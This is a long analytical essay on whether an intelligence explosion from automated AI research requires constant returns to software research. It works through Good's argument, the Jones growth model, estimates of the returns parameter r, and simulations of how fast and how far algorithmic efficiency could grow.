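# Does an intelligence explosion require constant returns to software research? The argument and the evidence on algorithmic progress

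## Good's argument and its unstated premise about research

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then do the research faster, so that progress accelerates with each round. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has become a practical matter because of how AI companies now work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that those companies aim to automate the rest of the research too.

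Progress in AI comes partly from hardware, meaning more and better chips, and partly from software, including algorithms, data, code and the way researchers run their projects. Algorithmic progress is the part of software progress that reduces the computing power, or "compute", needed to reach a given level of AI performance. Researchers usually express it as a doubling time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year, algorithmic efficiency doubles every year. A steady doubling time produces exponential growth, a thousandfold in ten doublings, but an explosion requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

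Developers spend compute on training models, running the finished models (inference) and testing research ideas through experiments. Algorithmic progress adds research labour by making inference more efficient. If better software halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run two. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models based on this link include a growing workforce but not growing intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

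Much of the recent debate is about whether better software could drive the whole acceleration if the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces two names for this scenario, "software intelligence explosion" and "software-only singularity", to papers from 2025. The scenario is treated separately because it could happen faster. Chan and colleagues note that a company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost at once, while better chips require manufacturing and construction that take years. A feedback loop through software needs only the data centres a company already has, so chip production doesn't limit its speed.

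### From better machines to an explosion

The original argument is due to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. It takes up a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Step by step, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
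3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor could do the same, and so could every successor after that.
6. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good did not write out step 4 or step 5. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies step 4 in *The Singularity* (2010), and Ord says the repetition in step 5 is implicit in Good's text.

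Step 6 does not follow from steps 1 to 5, even if all five are true. They imply an endless series of machines, each better than the one before, but the total improvement can still be very small. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Over the whole infinite series, these gains compound to about 21 per cent, which is too little to count as an explosion.

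The gains might also stay the same size but take longer and longer to find. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in 1996 on the Extropians mailing list, in a passage that survives in a reply by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson wrote that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings take longer over each step than their less intelligent predecessors did, and that "we know far too little" to rule this out.

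So Good's argument has an unstated premise about research, which is that each generation's design ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the next improvement. If the two grow equally fast, progress continues at its old rate, and it accelerates only if ability grows faster.

### A fixed amount of work per doubling

Yudkowsky answered Hanson with arithmetic. Computer power doubles every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. If the chip designers are AI systems that run on the chips they design, the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to 4, so computer power would go to infinity four years after AI systems match human researchers.

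The example assumes that each doubling of computer speed will always take the same amount of research work, two years of thinking. Yudkowsky told Hanson that this recursive Moore's law would outpace the difficulty of any task, however that difficulty scales. But the one task in the example, doubling the speed of computers, never gets harder, so Yudkowsky was assuming what Hanson had questioned. Hanson (1996) answered that computer power is not the same thing as smartness and that the claim about doublings needed more argument. By September 1998 Yudkowsky was describing the series as an illustration of positive feedback and conceding that nothing justified an endlessly constant doubling time.

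The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had put the same reasoning into equations a decade earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lets *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, and *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then:

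- d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*: the community grows as money buys machines.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *a* × *c*: computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community.

Solomonoff sets the constant *a* so that a community of size 1 halves the price of computing every four years. A community of size 2 then needs two years, and a community of size 8 needs six months. Every halving therefore takes four community-years of work (size multiplied by time), which is the assumption of Yudkowsky's series in another form.

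Under the two equations, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive rate of spending. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years if a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, a machine workforce as large as the human one. It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 with a hundredth. Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations fail somewhere before that point, and thought the most doubtful assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and the expectation that more would be discovered rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

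### The premise made explicit

Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It states that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Suppose humans can build a system δ times as capable as themselves, where δ is greater than 1. If the thesis is true, that system can build one at least δ times as capable as itself, and after *n* generations capability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Chalmers adds that the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

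The thesis, though, describes growth per generation rather than per year. If capability grows by a constant factor each generation, its yearly growth rate rises only if the generations get shorter. Chalmers relies on a separate premise for speed, which is that the machines will run on much faster hardware than human brains.

Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He briefly defends proportionality by arguing that Turing's advantage in design ability over an average person was relatively small, yet it let him design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

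Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the premise as a question about investment, asking how much new cognitive ability an AI system gets back when it uses its existing ability to make better minds. Yudkowsky calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, the uranium pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a pile goes on to produce an average of *k* new neutrons, and the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky sorts opinion on AI into an "intelligence fizzle" for *k* below 1, a "combustion" like ordinary economic growth for *k* slightly above 1, and an "explosion" for *k* far above 1. The speed of a reaction also depends on when the new neutrons appear. Most appear at once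 but a few arrive late, and Fermi's reaction depended on the late ones. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky also insisted on measuring progress against work rather than time. Chips improved because engineers solved increasingly difficult problems, and faster engineers would have solved them sooner. However, historical records show the dates of the doublings much better than the effort behind them. Yudkowsky examined chess programs, chip-making, human evolution and the output of scientific papers, found that their returns followed very different patterns, and concluded that no single law of growth covers them all.

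### Thorstad's objection and the reply

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the record does support a general expectation, an unfavourable one, that research gets harder as it proceeds. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In drug development, a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip-makers sustained Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing their research effort while, on the estimate of the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI systems would not solve this, because the remaining problems are harder whoever works on them. On this view, the Turing example is a single data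 point from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

The criticism of the Turing example is fair. A burst of progress at the start of a field reveals almost nothing about the fortieth round of improvement. The wider objection is less decisive than it looks. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, which is true, but in a feedback loop the researchers' ability compounds as well. What counts is which of the two grows faster. Yudkowsky's series shows this if the work per doubling is allowed to rise while the researchers still double in speed each time:

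| Research work for each new doubling | Calendar years for the first four doublings | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Accelerates; the series sums to 4 years |
| 50 per cent more than the last | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Accelerates; the series sums to 8 years |
| Twice the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Slows down |

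In the second row, good ideas get harder to find at every step, but progress still accelerates. Under Moore's law, research effort rose eighteenfold over the twenty-one or so doublings between 1971 and 2014, which is about 14 per cent more work per doubling. Productivity therefore fell, but the work required came nowhere near doubling each time. This doesn't show that chips could have exploded, because making chips faster doesn't make chip designers faster in the same proportion, and software may be harder to improve than hardware. But evidence of diminishing returns doesn't by itself show that they diminish too fast for progress to accelerate.

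Chan and colleagues make the same reply using what is now the field's standard measure, the returns to research effort, or *r*. This is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Once AI systems do all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. This calculation already includes diminishing returns. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the explosion already build them into their models, and Ord notes that several recent models start from a growth equation by the economist Charles Jones in which new ideas get steadily harder to find.

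Thorstad has a stronger case when he demands that rapid growth be sustained. World population grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026, but growth slowed. A feedback loop in AI research could level off in the same way, and no measurement of its present strength would rule that out. Ord replies that a model of explosive growth can be a good one without being right forever, so long as it fits over a wide range of capabilities before some limit takes over. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version, which is easier to defend, is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Both replies shift the dispute to how far the acceleration would go before it stopped.

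### Three meanings of "constant returns"

The claim that an intelligence explosion requires constant returns to research is hard to assess because the phrase has at least three meanings.

It can mean equal difficulty, where every doubling of efficiency takes the same amount of work as the one before, so there is no fishing-out. This case is the top row of the table, and Solomonoff assumed it in 1985.

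"Constant returns" can mean returns exactly at the threshold. Each doubling of efficiency then takes twice as much work as the last, but researchers who are twice as fast finish it in the same time, so progress stays at the same pace. An economist might well call this constant returns, since doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency once more, which is an *r* of 1.

Constant returns can also mean that the extra work per doubling, whether 50 per cent or 200 per cent, stays the same for every future doubling. All four rows of the table have this property, including the one in which progress slows down. Real research need not have it, since a field could start in the row with 50 per cent more work per doubling and move to the row where the work triples as the easy improvements run out.

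Which of these, if any, does an explosion in AI software need? How much more work does each doubling of algorithmic efficiency take than the last, and over how many doublings does that figure hold?

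## The threshold for acceleration

Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast research gets harder, how much extra researchers add to progress, and how many extra researchers better software provides. Charles Jones's 1995 growth equation covers the first two, and full automation adds the third.

### The Jones model

In the form that Chan and colleagues use, the equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

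- *A* is the quality of AI software, measured here as algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises.
- *E* is research effort, the amount of research labour at work at a given moment.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast.
- β (beta) is how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

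Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the proportional improvement per month or year:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

More effort raises the growth rate and past progress lowers it. Each time a team of fixed size doubles *A*, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. If β is 0, every doubling takes the same work. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last if β is 0.58, twice as much if β is 1, and three times as much if β is 1.58.

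λ is usually thought to be below 1, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate each other's results. It could also be above 1 if researchers make each other more productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for falling research productivity across industries, products and firms and found it everywhere. The working paper behind that article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), simply sets λ to 1. One of its reasons is that duplication should matter less when a field grows gradually than when it doubles within a year. That reason doesn't carry over well to AI, since an automated workforce might double several times in a year. A value of λ that fits decades of gradual growth could be too high for it.

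### When AI systems do the research

As long as humans do the research, *E* doesn't depend on *A*, because a better algorithm doesn't produce more human researchers. Full automation makes *E* depend on *A*, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The simplest assumption is that research effort is proportional to software efficiency, or *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant that converts efficiency into research effort (unrelated to the *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor).

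Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives:

1. d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × (*kA*)^λ
2. d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)
3. growth rate of *A* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

Since *k*^λ is constant, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ/β.

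| Returns to research effort | Each doubling of efficiency takes | Path of efficiency under the equation |
|---|---|---|
| *r* above 1 (λ larger than β) | Less time than the last | Faster than exponential, reaching infinity at a finite date |
| *r* equal to 1 (λ equal to β) | The same time as the last | Steady exponential growth |
| *r* below 1 (λ smaller than β) | More time than the last | Slower than exponential, but with no upper limit |

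Ord's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions uses *r* for a different quantity, so its values of *r* are not comparable with these.

Software progress can be fast for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. On the same assumptions, it would improve roughly another fourfold in the second year. Most of that speed comes from the short first doubling. Forethought puts the doubling time before automation at about six months and guesses that a huge AI workforce could cut it to a month or two. This initial speed-up needs no feedback, so a burst of fast progress just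 after automation would not show that *r* is above 1.

Acceleration requires only that β be smaller than λ. β need not be 0, which would mean that every doubling is equally difficult. This is easy to miss because economists have their own version of constant returns. Many growth models assume "constant research productivity", meaning that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth for ever. Bloom and colleagues reject this assumption, which is equivalent to a β of 0. But in those models the number of researchers does not depend on what they discover. If it rose in proportion to *A*, a β of 0 would produce acceleration, and a β equal to λ would be enough for steady exponential growth.

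### Moore's law and the threshold

The ratio *r* = λ/β can be worked out from the history of human research before automation. If *A* has grown at a steady rate, then *E*^λ and *A*^β must have grown at the same rate as each other, so *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *E*. In practice, this means counting how many times the output doubled for each doubling of the input. Measuring the input as current effort or as all the research done so far gives the same result, because when effort grows steadily for long enough, the running total grows at the same rate.

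Research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled 21 or 22 times. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which implies an *r* of about 5. Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2, which also gives an *r* of 5 if λ is 1. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year over the same period.

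The estimate of *r* depends somewhat on whose research is counted. Across the whole industry, research effort rose 8-fold by the narrowest measure and 26-fold by the broadest, which would put *r* between about 4.6 and 7. Intel's own research effort rose 347-fold, which gives an *r* of about 2.5, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth is a poor guide to the industry's.

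Falling research productivity is a poor guide to the threshold, as a comparison between chips and the whole US economy shows. Research productivity in the economy fell by about 5 per cent a year from the 1930s, more slowly than in chips. But the output of that research, the efficiency with which the economy turns labour and capital into goods, grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year, against 35 per cent for chip density. Bloom and colleagues put β for the economy at 3.4, so *r* is about 0.3, much lower than for chips. For corn yields, β is between 4.5 and 7.2 depending on the measure. Returns differ too much between fields for the chip figure to be used as an estimate for AI software.

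There is another reason not to apply the *r* of 5 for chips to AI software. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That spending pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people, so the figure describes what happens when labour and capital grow together. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower when only labour increases.

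### Why *r* does not set the speed

Chan and colleagues work through an example for AI using a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of central estimates from three areas of AI research. The ratio *r* is then 1.39 and the difference λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The pace has risen tenfold after roughly eight and a half doublings, about 17 months from the start, so progress that originally took a year then takes about five weeks. If nothing intervened, efficiency in the equation would become infinite two months later.

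The 17 months are more an illustration of the arithmetic than a forecast. The example assumes that *r* never falls and that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, holds research back, so progress could take longer. But it also starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial speed-up, which would shorten the time. Every interval scales with the first, so if the first doubling took one month, the further tenfold increase would take less than four.

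The result also depends on the particular values of λ and β, and not just on their ratio. Suppose that λ is 0.50 and β is 0.36. The ratio is almost exactly the same, but the same arithmetic gives a much slower acceleration:

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.50, β = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| λ − β | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 91% |
| Doublings until the pace is tenfold | 8.5 | 24 |
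| Time until the pace is tenfold | 17 months | 44 months |
| Total gain in efficiency by then | About 370-fold | About 14 million-fold |

The difference λ − β equals λ × (1 − 1/*r*), so for a given *r*, a lower λ means slower acceleration. If parallel AI researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, λ is low, and an explosion is still possible but builds up over years.

The bottom row may matter more than the time. *r* has to stay at 1.39 while efficiency improves a few hundredfold with the higher λ, but 14 million-fold with the lower λ, which leaves far more room for the easy ideas to run out.

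Researchers can't distinguish these two cases using a record of steady growth. Such a record fixes the ratio of λ to β, as the chip example did, but any pair of values with the same ratio fits it equally well. Even a precise measurement of *r* from steady growth would therefore not determine the speed of the explosion. To separate the two cases, researchers need to see how the pace of progress responded in periods when effort grew unusually fast or slowly.

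### Adding up the feedback

The Jones model has one formula for difficulty and one for effort, but real AI development is messier. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a test that uses elasticities and does not depend on the exact formulas. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed.

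The method is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each input to whatever it affects, and to attach an elasticity to each arrow. A feedback path is any route from algorithmic efficiency back to the speed at which efficiency improves. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total strength of the feedback is the sum over all the paths. If the sum is above 1, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the speed of improvement by more than 1 per cent, so the growth rate rises. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows.

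In the simplest version there are two paths:

- Past progress changes the difficulty of further progress. In the Jones model this elasticity is 1 − β.
- Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. When *E* = *kA*, this path has a strength of 1 × λ.

The sum is 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, the same threshold as before. It is −0.01 + 1.40 = 1.39 with the numbers from Chan and colleagues, and 0.64 + 0.50 = 1.14 in the slower example. The excess over 1 is λ − β, which sets the rate of acceleration. For chips, the direct path alone has a strength of 0.8, so a path from better chips back to chip research would have had to add more than 0.2 to make progress self-sustaining.

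Multiplying the elasticities along the path also explains why most feedback loops don't lead to accelerating progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including some at Xerox who were working on the next photocopier. But copying documents is such a small part of designing a photocopier that the elasticity was close to zero. AI research is different because AI might eventually do all of the research.

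The elasticities in this test need not be constant. A total above 1 at any given moment means that progress is accelerating at that moment. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts", because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of a training process than others. Suppose a process has two necessary steps, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold cut in the compute that step uses reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold cut reduces the total only to 50.5. Further improvements to that step would barely affect overall efficiency, even if AI remained just as good at making them.

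The test also covers only efficiency, not everything AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to optimise algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to the feedback loop. Algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while AI systems improved much more gradually at most other work, for instance because that work needs data that researchers can't produce quickly.

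Better AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data to improve AI further. The definition of a software intelligence explosion excludes this feedback by holding hardware fixed, so AI progress as a whole could accelerate even if the software loop alone fell short of the threshold.

### Does twice the efficiency mean twice the research?

The step from λ > β to an explosion relies on *E* = *kA*, the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. If *A* measures inference efficiency, this holds almost by definition, because the same compute can run proportionally more AI researchers. But Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of *r* for AI measure training efficiency, and more efficient training does not by itself produce more researchers. A developer has to turn the saving into research, either by training an equally capable model that needs less compute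 to run, or by using the same training compute to produce a more capable one.

A gain in training efficiency may not allow a proportional increase in the number of copies of a model that can be run. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in a footnote that halving the size of a language model roughly halves the cost of running it but cuts the cost of training it to a quarter, because smaller models also need less training data. Running twice as many copies would then require a fourfold gain in training efficiency. Their projections use the more generous assumption that doubling training efficiency doubles the number of copies. This fits the recent fall in the price of running models, although that price also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

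If a fourfold gain in efficiency only doubles research effort, the feedback through AI researchers is half as strong, and *r* has to be above 2 rather than above 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimate of 1.39 would then mean that progress slows down instead of speeding up.

More capable models could make up the shortfall. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in line with training efficiency. They call this assumption "potentially questionable" and suggest that the true gain could be larger, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. As evidence, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. They add that in some fields the best researchers are hundreds of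 times more productive than their colleagues, despite similar brains and education.

These examples show that numbers can't always replace ability. They don't show how much a doubling of training efficiency improves research ability, which is the quantity the model depends on. Forethought observes that developers tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than cheaper ones, which suggests that they find capability more valuable. But customers pay for many things besides AI research, so this preference may not reflect how valuable capability is for research.

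Forethought avoids the problem by counting a capability gain as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. Research effort is then proportional to software quality by definition. But the historical records that researchers use to estimate *r* are in units of training compute, and nobody has a reliable way to convert them to Forethought's measure.

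The number of AI researchers raises a separate doubt. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems do. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The exponent λ already allows for duplicated work, so subtracting that effect from *E* would count it twice. But λ might fall as the workforce grows a thousandfold, since some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers are available. Economists have checked the Jones model against research workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, and those data could not reveal such a fall.

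Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each doubling of training efficiency adds to effective research effort, which nobody has measured directly. With *r* at 1.39, each doubling has to add at least 65 per cent. By the footnote's arithmetic, smaller, cheaper models would add about 41 per cent, so the rest would have to come from AI systems that are better at research.

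## What follows if returns fall as software improves

An intelligence explosion does not require constant returns to research. Progress accelerates as long as *r* is above 1, even if *r* starts falling with the first doubling. The size of the explosion depends on how many doublings happen before *r* falls to 1, and on how far above 1 *r* is during those doublings.

### A worked illustration

Chan and colleagues' example starts with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months and a λ − β of 0.39. The table compares three cases. In the first, λ − β stays at 0.39. In the second, it drops by 0.04 with each doubling because improvements get harder to find at an increasing rate. In the third, it is below the threshold from the start, at −0.2. The 0.04 and the −0.2 are arbitrary values chosen for illustration.

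| | λ − β stays at 0.39 | λ − β falls by 0.04 per doubling | λ − β stays at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*, if λ is 1.40 | 1.39 | Falls from 1.39 to about 1 over ten doublings | 0.88 |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 18 months | 21 months | 91 months |
| Pace after ten doublings, compared with the start | 15 times | 4.3 times (the peak) | A quarter |
| Time for the next ten doublings | About 1 month | 16 months | 30 years |

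Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. At the starting pace they would take 45 months, so the second case is still a large acceleration, and the fall in returns delays the thousandfold gain by only three months. After that the pace declines slowly, returning to its starting level after about twenty doublings, a millionfold gain. Those twenty doublings take 37 months, compared with 90 at the starting pace.

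The first two cases look almost the same for the first year. After four doublings, they are about a week apart. A company that saw its research speed up for a year would learn very little from that about whether the pace would peak eight months later.

The rate of decline strongly affects how long the acceleration lasts and how strong it is. If λ − β fell by 0.08 with each doubling, the pace would peak after five doublings at 2.2 times its starting level. If λ − β fell by 0.02 with each doubling, the pace would peak after twenty doublings at 16 times its starting level.

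Whether the second case counts as an intelligence explosion depends partly on the definition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) requires the growth rate to keep rising indefinitely, so the second case does not qualify. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time, although they add that a temporary acceleration would still be notable. These definitions help classify equations, but no physical process can satisfy them for ever. A thousandfold gain in 21 months would have much the same consequences whether or not the growth rate fell afterwards.

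### Why returns must eventually fall

Every level of performance needs some minimum amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, point out that a basic calculator will never match a top human expert, however good its software. Algorithmic efficiency therefore has a maximum. Once software reaches it, more research can't double efficiency again, and *r* is 0. Before then, *r* could decline gradually or stay high until software is very close to the maximum, but it can't stay above 1 for ever.

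Some parts of the software are much closer to their limits than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels are 50 per cent efficient now, their efficiency can at most double, while other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

Progress could also stall well before the ultimate limit. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of a particular kind of algorithm, since even the best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible use of the same compute. The AI system that starts the process may have limitations that stop progress even sooner, so two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence,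 and then predicting the result from ideals such as perfect rationality.

### How far away the limit is

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room software will have to improve once AI can fully automate AI research. They measure this room in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and estimate it in two steps, first up to the level of human learning and then beyond it.

They assume the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person who becomes an expert in that time uses roughly 10²⁴ operations. They also assume that the first AI system able to automate AI research will need 10²⁸ operations to train. Human learning would then be four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more efficient. Because both figures are so uncertain, they allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

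The second step goes from the efficiency of human learning to the limit. The largest possible gain here arises because the brain seems to get too little data for its size. The Chinchilla paper, a 2022 DeepMind study, implied that a language model should train on about 20 words or word fragments for each of its adjustable parameters. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, which play a similar role to parameters, but at one data point a second it takes in only 10⁹ data points in 30 years. If the Chinchilla rule applied to brains, a smaller brain with far more experience than a human lifetime allows could perform just as well on about 30,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden put the possible gain at between 10-fold and 100,000-fold, and add a factor of 3 to 10 because human experts spend most of their lives on things other than their speciality.

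Better data and better learning algorithms bring the total to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two steps gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute, which combines hardware growth with software gains, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

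The first step is stronger than the second because human learning exists, though the 10²⁴ operations leave out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. The second step extends a rule for language models to brains, where it may not hold, and relies on guesses about algorithms that nobody has invented.

There is also no precedent for gains on this scale in AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its basic training task fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is just under three orders of magnitude. The comparison is imperfect because this figure measures the compute needed to reach an old level of performance, while Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more capability the same compute could produce. Reductions at a fixed level probably run out sooner, since nobody will ever train a human-level AI with the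 compute that GPT-4 needs to produce a single word.

### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after full automation, holding compute fixed. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold on the first day.

Progress doesn't become 900 times faster, because parallel researchers duplicate each other's work and there is no more compute for experiments than before. Davidson and Houlden collect several estimates of how much faster it would become:

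- Five AI researchers who answered a survey expected AI progress as a whole to speed up between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so they convert this into a tenfold speed-up of software.
- The same researchers gave higher figures when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, equivalent to 28 times for software.
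- The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast from 2025, asked researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the compute. With some further assumptions, the answers imply a speed-up of 21 times.
- A simple growth model gives 15 times. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 2.8, and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by 5.5. Speed is worth more because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work.

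Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They chose lower values than most of the estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easier improvements before full automation arrives. All these figures are judgements about a situation nobody has experienced, and a survey of five people can't reduce the uncertainty much.

### The simulation

After the initial jump, the outcome depends on *r*. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, derived from data on human research and a series of adjustments. Their *r* is not directly comparable with the 1.39 from Chan and colleagues, because Davidson and Houlden hold experimental compute fixed and use Forethought's broader measure of software, which counts gains in capability as well as efficiency. By that measure, they assume software has recently doubled every three months.

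One of the adjustments already accounts for falling returns. It lowers *r* from 1.7 to 1.2 to allow for software progress before full automation. The model then subtracts the same amount from *r* with every doubling, so that *r* reaches 0 when software reaches its limit.

Under this rule, if *r* starts at 1.2, progress accelerates until *r* falls to 1, one sixth of the way to the limit, and then slows. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of the range, the acceleration lasts for a little under two orders of magnitude. If *r* starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for 72 per cent of the way. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes an earlier guess by Davidson that a software singularity would last for two or three orders of magnitude if it happened at all.

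To turn the ranges into probabilities, Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with values drawn at random from each range, and count how often a given amount of progress fits into a given period:

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

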